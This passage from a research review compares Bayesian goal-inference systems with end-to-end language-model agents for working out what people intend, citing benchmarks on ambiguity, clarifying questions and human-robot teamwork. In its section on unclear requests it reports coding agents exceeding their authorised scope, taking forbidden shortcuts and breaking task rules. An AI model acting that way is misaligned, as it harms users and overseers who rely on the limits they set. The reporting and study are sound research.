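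A second experiment tested which part of the work the language model should do. Seven models judged ten different walks. The table shows how closely their posteriors correlated with those of a hand-written Bayesian model that assigned each restaurant a 95% prior probability of being open.

| Language model | Program applies Bayes' rule | Model applies Bayes' rule | All steps in one prompt | General step-by-step reasoning |
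|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.61 | −0.03 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.13 | −0.09 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.68 | −0.06 | – | – |
| Mixtral | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | −0.02 | 0.17 | −0.21 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Even models that could not do the arithmetic of updating gave useful likelihoods. GPT-4o could also do the arithmetic, so newer models may need less help with it. All the models in the table date from 2024 or earlier.

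On MMToM-QA's questions about goals, LAIP with GPT-4 scored 67.5%, about twice as high as GPT-4 alone but lower than people. It scored 80.4% when the person in the question had just updated a belief, but only 46.6% when the person held a false belief. A version of BIP-ALM scored 68.0% on the false-belief questions.

Dixon's results seem to favor the probabilities a model assigns to answer phrases over those it writes out as numbers. On 200 short market summaries, the assigned probabilities identified the right state 88.5% of the time, compared with 81.5% for the written ones. But the written numbers were final answers, and Gelpí and colleagues also got poor results when they asked for the posterior directly. Dixon did not test asking a model for likelihoods and having a program compute the posterior.

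It is unclear whether this method would work for sentences. A person in the restaurant task has a few possible moves, so a model can compare them. The sentences a person might say can't be listed this way, and it is hard to judge whether "Can you pass me the red key?" should have a probability of 0.02 or 0.002.

Gelpí and colleagues met a similar problem when they let actions take any form. In this test, Carol tries to learn her colleague Alice's favourite food from what Alice has for lunch. The language model wrote six things Alice might do, and the program measured how similar each text was to a description of what she actually did. LAIP put 37% of the probability on Alice's two true preferences, Thai and Indian food, a clear improvement on the 5% that GPT-4o put on them when asked directly. But similar texts can describe opposite choices, such as "she orders the curry" and "she avoids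 the curry".

One workable option is to rate how natural the sentence would be from someone with each plan, using a scale with a few points, as Thought-tracing does for actions. If the highest rating counts as 90% and the lowest as 5%, one sentence can't shift the odds between two plans by more than a factor of 18. This prevents extreme errors, but it also limits how much a perfectly clear request can count as evidence.

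### Translating the sentence first

Most of the errors described so far arise because the program scores a sentence's exact wording. It could instead translate the sentence into a formal representation of its meaning and use only that in the inference. Two paraphrases with the same translation would then have the same effect.

Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind*, using sentences about a player's beliefs. The player had to search mazes for keys hidden in boxes. Forty-two people watched animations of the player and wrote sentences such as "The player believes that box 3 is empty." Another 198 people rated how likely selected sentences were to be true.

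Llama 3.1, in a version with eight billion parameters, translated each sentence into a notation for beliefs, with a grammar to keep the result well formed. The example becomes:

believes(player, formula(empty(box3)))

The program then inferred the player's goal and beliefs from her movements and calculated how well they supported the formula. It counted "believes" as true if the player gave the statement a probability of at least 0.75. The threshold was 0.2 for "might" and 0.95 for "must".

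The choice of notation mattered a great deal. In a lower-level notation that could express all the same meanings, the model itself had to write out the probability comparison behind "believes". The table shows the share of 125 translations that matched the researchers' own in meaning.

| Translator | Notation for beliefs | Lower-level notation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B with a grammar | 91% | 42% |
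| Llama 3.1 8B without a grammar | 69% | 36% |
| Gemini Flash 8B without a grammar | 80% | 68% |

Llama made one error in the lower-level notation by adding a claim that box 3 really was empty, which the grammar could not prevent. Gemini Flash was instruction-tuned, and its ten attempts at each sentence were so similar that taking a majority vote did not help. This fits the concern about tuned models that led Zhi-Xuan and colleagues to choose base models for CLIPS.

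The full system's scores correlated with people's ratings at 0.76, or 0.81 when it used the researchers' own translations. GPT-4o reached 0.52 at best, although its prompt included a detailed account of the scene and people's ratings of four other sentences. It tended to give high ratings to sentences that people found quite unlikely. The researchers had fitted the thresholds and β to the same ratings, which favours their system, but they report that it still did better than GPT-4o even when they chose the settings to make it do badly.

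This is good evidence that language models can translate varied sentences accurately within one small domain. It is weaker evidence that they can help infer goals from requests, because the system judges whether a sentence is true, and a request is neither true nor false. Speakers also leave most true things unsaid, so a program still has to estimate why a speaker chose to mention a particular fact.

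For requests, Bayes' rule shows how a translation could replace the usual score:

P(utterance | plan) ∝ Σ P(command | utterance) / P(command) × P(command | plan)

The sum runs over commands, and the language model supplies P(command | utterance), the probability of each translation. The overall probability of the sentence is the same for every plan, so it cancels, which removes most of the effects of length and rare words. P(command) is how often the translator would produce that command in general. Dividing by it corrects for a translator that favours some commands whatever the speaker says.

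The ratio now depends on how confident the translator is. Suppose the plan for A produces a request for a red key half the time, the plan for B produces one for a blue key half the time, and the two commands are equally common overall. If the translator assigns "Can you pass me the red key?" a 0.98 probability of meaning red and 0.02 of meaning blue, the sentence favours A by 49 to 1. If the probabilities are 0.999 and 0.001, the ratio is 999 to 1. A good translator will assign a probability close to 1 that "red" means red, but the inference also needs to allow for a speaker who said "red" and meant blue.

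Translation also adds to the work of specifying the domain. Ying and colleagues wrote by hand both the notation for beliefs and 36 example translations. The inference had to cover the player's possible beliefs as well as her goals, which gave between 120 and several thousand combinations in these small mazes. Inference took as little as 0.1 seconds per action with the fewest combinations and up to 20 seconds with the most.

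## What end-to-end language-model agents show

In an end-to-end agent, a language model reads the person's instruction, a record of events so far and a description of the scene, then produces the next action. It may first write some reasoning, including a guess at what the person wants. No separate program assigns probabilities to goals, so anything the agent infers about intent is in that text or in the model's weights. The agent also has no goal list to extend, no PDDL to correct and no likelihoods to calibrate.

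Such an agent also needs a harness, a program that assembles the text for the model, carries out the actions the model chooses and returns the results. If a user asked the agent to plan her evening, it could read her calendar and a restaurant's page and start clicking, even though nobody had described either site in a formal notation.

### When the request states the goal

End-to-end language-model agents already do much practical software work. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted 48 tasks from two existing benchmarks for *AM-Bench*. The tasks included setting a directory's permissions, transcribing audio and writing a report from access logs. They ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in each of four harnesses, with a five-minute limit per run. An automatic evaluator checked whether the agent finished the task and whether it obeyed the task's rules, such as staying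 out of protected files.

When given the version of each task that stated the full goal, the necessary context and the rules, the agents finished at least 57% of runs on average and obeyed the rules in at least 73%. These minimums follow from the measured drops of 57.2 and 73.0 percentage points when requests were less clear, and the actual rates may be much higher.

Several other common benchmarks also tell the agent its goal. WebArena sets tasks on websites, AppWorld in simulated apps, and Terminal-Bench at a command line. In τ-bench, by contrast, a simulated customer reveals parts of the request during a conversation. A high score on the first three shows that an agent can achieve a goal it is given, but is weak evidence that it can infer one.

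Recent models can also do much of what a planner does when given the goal. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) compares them with three conventional planners on eight domains from a planning competition, allowing the planners 30 minutes per task. In two of the domains, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each matched or beat all three planners, and in one of those two, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks. According to *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro's plans for stacking blocks were close to the shortest possible, and the model still did well when the researchers disguised the problems.

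Inverse planning depends on the same skill, but neither study asked the models to infer a goal from someone else's actions.

### The argument from success

The argument against inverse planning is that end-to-end agents work in open domains without an explicit posterior over goals, so an assistant for open domains does not need one.

These agents largely work in open domains. Nobody gives a coding agent a list of goals or a PDDL model of the files, and it can attempt any request someone can type. However, the evidence that they work comes from tasks whose results a program can check, and it would be hard to write a program that checks whether someone's evening went as she wanted.

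The agents keep no explicit posterior, but they may still infer goals. Suppose an agent sees a player walk left, reads her request for a red key, and fetches the key she needs for the gem on the left. Its choice depends on the same evidence that CLIPS uses. A model trained on large amounts of text about people may have learned to weigh such evidence without writing down a probability. Its success would then show that an assistant can infer goals without a separate component for doing so, which is a weaker claim than that it doesn't need to infer goals at all.

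The conclusion is safest for the kind of task on which the agents succeed. Given a request to count the lines in a named file, for example, CLIPS would put nearly all the probability on one goal from the start, so its inference would add nothing. But an agent that can complete a clearly stated task may still fail to notice when a request is unclear.

The reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton gave a more general reason to favor end-to-end agents in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". He argued that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs, and that general methods able to use more computation repeatedly overtook those programs. CLIPS contains a lot of built-in understanding, such as its hand-picked list of actions worth mentioning.

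Sutton recommended two general methods, search and learning. A planner is a search program, and Bayes' rule is also general, so his argument counts mainly against the hand-written parts of CLIPS, which later systems have begun to replace with sampling and language models.

The argument for relying on more computation also depends on having a way to score a program's attempts. A game of Go has a winner, and a coding task has tests that pass or fail, so a program can practise on millions of examples and get a score on each. No comparable score exists for whether a program understood what a stranger meant. More computation will help less with unclear requests if the training tasks are all clear.

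### When the request leaves something out

Huang and colleagues tested this by removing information from their 48 tasks. Each task had six less clear versions, with the goal, context or rules either ambiguous or missing. In one task, the original request was for a line count of a file. The ambiguous version was for a suitable summary of the file, and the version with the goal missing named the file without specifying what to produce. The evaluator always judged the result against the original request. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

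An unclear goal lowered the completion rate by 57.2 points. Unclear context, such as several possible data sources with no indication of which to trust, made the agents use about 66,600 more tokens (words or word fragments) per run without improving their success. When the rules were unclear, the agents still finished most tasks, and the completion rate fell by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that obeyed the rules fell by 73.0 points.

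These drops reflect more than failures of inference. Some agents stopped to ask a question, which was often the right thing to do, but the test never provided a reply. In other runs, the information needed was gone. If nothing in the request or the files favours a line count over a word count, for example, no posterior can recover which one was intended. CLIPS would have had no advantage here, because these tasks included no human whose movements it could observe.

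*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) separates two kinds of mistake that are easy to confuse. Its benchmark has 69 families of tasks in running and maintaining software systems, based on real incidents. The researchers varied how clear the user's intent was, how clearly the request identified its target, and how much damage a mistake could do, while keeping the safe action the same. They tested five configurations of the coding agents OpenCode, Claude Code and Codex.

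Agents acted on the wrong target mainly because the intended target was ambiguous. Signs that a mistake could do a lot of damage only weakly affected their behaviour. This is worrying because a cautious assistant would need to be surer of the target before deleting a database than before reading a log.

The study separately counts actions that exceeded the authorised scope. Agents in 2026 sometimes took such actions, but this alone does not show that they misread anyone's intent, because an agent can know what its user wants and still take a forbidden shortcut to get it.

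### Whether agents ask

An agent that can't work out what someone wants can ask. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models a tool for putting questions to the user, and ran each of them through 100 sessions of office tasks with incomplete instructions:

| Model | Sessions with at least one question | Average point of the first question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the way through |
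| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the way through |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | – |

All three models worked on incomplete instructions in the same simulated company, so the large differences between them probably reflect how each model tends to behave more than how unclear the tasks were. Timing is also a problem, because an agent that asks halfway through may already have done work that the answer makes useless.

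The harness affects these habits as well. Huang and colleagues found that the rate of questions varied more between harnesses than between models. They also estimated how much an answer would have helped, by replacing the result of each run that contained a question with the same agent's average result on the complete version of the task:

gain = average of C × (F − J)

C is 1 if the agent asked a question in that run and 0 otherwise. J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 otherwise. F is the agent's success rate with complete information. As an invented example, suppose an agent asks in 40 of 100 runs, fails in all 40 because nobody replies, and succeeds 80% of the time with complete information. The gain is 0.4 × 0.8, or 32 percentage points. If it asks in two of the 100 runs instead, the gain is 1.6 percentage points.

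The estimates suggest that answering the agents' questions would let them finish much of the work they left undone, but would not prevent most of the rule violations. This is probably because an agent has little reason to ask about a rule it has never heard of. With answers, the agents would also do better on tasks with a missing goal than on tasks with an ambiguous one, whereas without answers they did worse. One explanation is that a missing goal is easy to notice, while an ambiguous request looks complete to an agent that has thought of only one meaning.

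These figures are optimistic because they assume that the user's answer supplies all the missing information and that the agent then works as if it had started with that information.

Training can improve an agent's decisions about whether to ask a question. *CLEAT* (2026) presents an agent trained for this purpose and tests it on IN3 (Intention-in-Interaction), a set of vague and clear instructions. The agent asked a question on 85.6% of the vague instructions, and its decisions about whether to ask were right 83.95% of the time across the vague and clear instructions. The second measure is needed because an agent that always asked would score 100% on the first. CLEAT scored higher on both measures than the other methods compared.

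Some tests make it easier for an agent to decide whether to ask for clarification. *ClarEval* (2026) rewrites clear programming problems to make them ambiguous, but its prompt tells the agent to ask questions if an instruction is ambiguous or lacks important details. An agent that does well with this reminder might still guess without it.

### Naming the intention before acting

Comparing the same model with and without explicit inference about intent is the easiest way to judge whether that inference helps. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions*, using a method called FISER. In their example, a woman tidying a room puts several books into a box, then says, "Could you pass that from the sofa?" FISER first predicts what she wants the robot to do, such as hand her the book on the sofa, and then chooses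 the robot's actions.

They tested it on HandMeThat, a simulated household that the robot reads about as text. The requests have four levels of difficulty:

1. The request is unambiguous, so the robot only has to plan.
2. The human's earlier actions show what she means.
3. The robot also has to consider why she chose those words. If there are books all over the room but only one coat, which is on the sofa, she would not need to add "from the sofa" to ask for the coat.
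4. The available information does not settle what she means, although some guesses are better than others.

The robot had one attempt at each request. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts.

| System | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 100 | 80 | 40 | 30 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, directly to actions | 72 | 16 | 5 | 9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo with advice about the domain | 82 | 25 | 13 | 9 |
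| GPT-4 Turbo, names the robot's task first | 80 | 36 | 18 | 17 |
| Small trained model, directly to actions | 77.7 | 55.3 | 36.3 | 38.3 |
| Small trained model, names the robot's task first | 89.0 | 74.0 | 52.3 | 42.7 |
| Small trained model, names the human's aim, then the task | 72.0 | 74.0 | 52.3 | 51.0 |

Naming the task first helped both GPT-4 Turbo and the small model, which had about five million parameters, at every level where the request was ambiguous. Also naming the human's wider aim helped the small model only at level 4, and worsened its performance at level 1, where the aim was irrelevant.

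Part of the small model's improvement may come from extra information in training. The version that named the task learned from examples labelled with the correct task, while the direct version saw only the correct actions. Wan and colleagues also used these labels to train a single system instead of two separate stages. At level 2 it scored 73.7%, almost the same as the two-stage version, but at level 1 it scored 74.3%, well below the two-stage version's 89.0%.

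The small models that named the task also beat the human participants at levels 3 and 4. Training on thousands of labelled requests had probably taught them how this benchmark generates requests, which a human seeing it for the first time could not know. That training data would not be available in a real kitchen.

FISER is evidence for inferring intent before acting, but only indirect evidence for inverse planning, because it learns to predict the intention from examples and has no planner that scores the human's actions under each goal. On an older version of HandMeThat, a 2024 system by Cao and colleagues that did search a symbolic space of goals scored 27.7% at level 1 and 24.8% at level 2, while FISER scored 89.7% and 63.0%. Level 1 has no ambiguity, so goal inference was not the 2024 system's only problem.

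GPT-4 Turbo's results are also out of date. At level 2, 36% of its failures were planning errors and 31% were mistakes about the human's intention. Newer models plan better, and many write out their reasoning before they act, so they may already do some of what FISER adds.

### Working beside a partner

Even when both partners know the goal, a helper has to work out what its partner will do next. *PARTNR* (Chang, Chhablani and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 100,000 household tasks in 60 simulated houses. The instructions state the goal, as in "Let's move all dirty plates to the sink", but leave the partners to divide the work.

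People completed 93% of the tasks. Two agents based on Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, one controlling the robot and one a simulated human, completed 30%. Most of this gap came from errors in perception and movement rather than in inferring intentions. When the simulator gave the agents accurate descriptions of what they had seen and carried out their movements perfectly, they completed 73%. This fell to 57% with learned movements, which sometimes failed, and to 30% when the robot also had to rely on its own vision. The models did not recover well when the robot failed to pick something up or mistook a shelf for a table.

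The number of steps is better evidence about coordination than the completion rate. A single model controlling both bodies took an average of 2,298 simulation steps. Two models that each controlled one body took 3,295, 43% more, and often repeated each other's work. One agent working alone took 2,519. All three arrangements completed 73% or 74% of the tasks.

Chang and colleagues then had 129 people work on 1,000 of the tasks:

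| Team | Tasks completed | Steps | Share of the work done by the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 93% | 3,047 | – |
| Two people, one controlling the robot | 93% | 2,370 | 59% |
| Person and Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 4,268 | 16% |
| Person and trained Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 3,443 | 26% |

With another person's help, people finished faster than they did alone, but with a robot controlled by a language model they finished slower than they did alone, even though the robot did some of the work. The smaller model, which the researchers had trained on successful examples, was a better partner than the large one. It ran 8.6 times faster, and a person may have already moved a plate by the time a slow helper decides what to do.

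CLIPS was designed for this problem, since its joint plans specify who does what. But its published tests did not include real human partners, a whole house, or errors in its own vision. The Llama models date from 2024, so their results are a poor guide to how well a current agent would share the work.

### The maze with newer models

GPT-4V did little better than guessing in the CLIPS mazes in early 2024, largely because it misread the pictures. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expected a strong language model to do better if it were given a symbolic description of the maze. Two later studies come close to testing this.

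Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025), in *Gricean Norms as a Basis for Effective Collaboration*, presented 25 of the CLIPS maze layouts to GPT-4 as text. The prompt showed each maze as a matrix, listed the objects and their positions, and included 14 worked examples. The researchers wrote 55 instructions, of which 20 were clear and the rest were incomplete, ambiguous, irrelevant or impossible to carry out.

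One version of the prompt added the philosopher Paul Grice's norms of cooperative speech, which are to be informative, truthful, relevant and clear. The model had to identify which norm an instruction broke before responding. It chose the right actions 95.27% of the time with the norms and 74.73% without them. When the human asked for "the red keys", the model with the norms identified two red doors in the way and fetched two keys, while the model without them fetched one. With the norms, GPT-4 identified all 35 unclear instructions but wrongly classed three of the 20 clear ones as incomplete.

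This is far better than GPT-4V's result, but the task was also different. If there were two red doors and the human asked for one to be opened, the correct response was to ask which one. CLIPS had to infer which door from the human's movements, but the prompt, as the paper describes it, contained no record of movements. The first author also scored the answers. GPT-4 still made mistakes about where things were and was bad at finding routes, so the researchers had it describe its actions in words instead of giving exact moves.

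In the other study, Ying and colleagues' test of LIRAS, o3 worked from pictures and matched people's judgments about as well as LIRAS did in 30 mazes with a human and an assistant. The correlation between o3's judgments and people's was 0.81, while GPT-4V's estimates of the goal in the CLIPS mazes had a correlation of only 0.10 with people's. But the mazes were different, and the researchers told o3 the grid's size and every action the players could take. They also averaged three of o3's answers, because single answers varied more and matched people's judgments less well.

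The old comparison no longer supports the general claim that end-to-end models can't infer goals in these mazes, because by 2025 one of them could do it from pictures. That model still did much worse than LIRAS in some other tests. Unlike the CLIPS experiments, neither study measured how much the models' help would shorten a human's route.

A proper rerun would give a current reasoning model the original 30 problems in symbolic form, including the human's movements, and score both its inferences and the help it gives. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

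### What each approach costs

Inverse planning has to plan for every hypothesis, so CLIPS would need 1,600 joint policies instead of 16 if its maze had 400 gems. An end-to-end agent calls the model once or a few times per decision, however many goals are possible. In PARTNR, the agents averaged between 13 and 24 decisions per task. Each call uses a model with billions of parameters, though, and uncertainty also adds computation, as with the extra 66,600 tokens in the tasks with unclear context.

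An agent's records are easy to read. Huang and colleagues could identify broken rules from logs of every action, and a user can read the reasoning that the agent wrote. But a log of actions does not show which other goals the agent considered or how close it came to choosing one of them. CLIPS computes a probability for each goal at every step, so a designer can find the step at which the wrong gem became the most probable goal.

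Those numbers also make it possible to adjust how cautious an assistant is, because a program with a posterior only has to compare its probability of being wrong with a different threshold. Suppose answering a question takes the user 1 unit of effort and undoing a wrong action takes 10. If the answer would resolve the uncertainty, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of being wrong is above 1 in 10. If the wrong action would delete a database that takes 1,000 units to restore, the threshold is 1 in 1,000.

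An end-to-end agent does not directly provide such a number. Its designers can run it several times on the same request and count how often its actions differ, but this is slow and imprecise. If ten runs all agree, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 26%, with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 would take thousands of runs. Even then, agreement would show only that the model is consistent. In the CLIPS mazes, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues found that GPT-4V tended to be confident where people were unsure, and vice versa.

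A posterior helps with these decisions only if it is roughly right, and it can be badly wrong when a player has misread the map or wants something not on the list of possible goals. An end-to-end agent that doesn't understand "Can you sort out the evening?" can at least ask, "What would you like me to do?"
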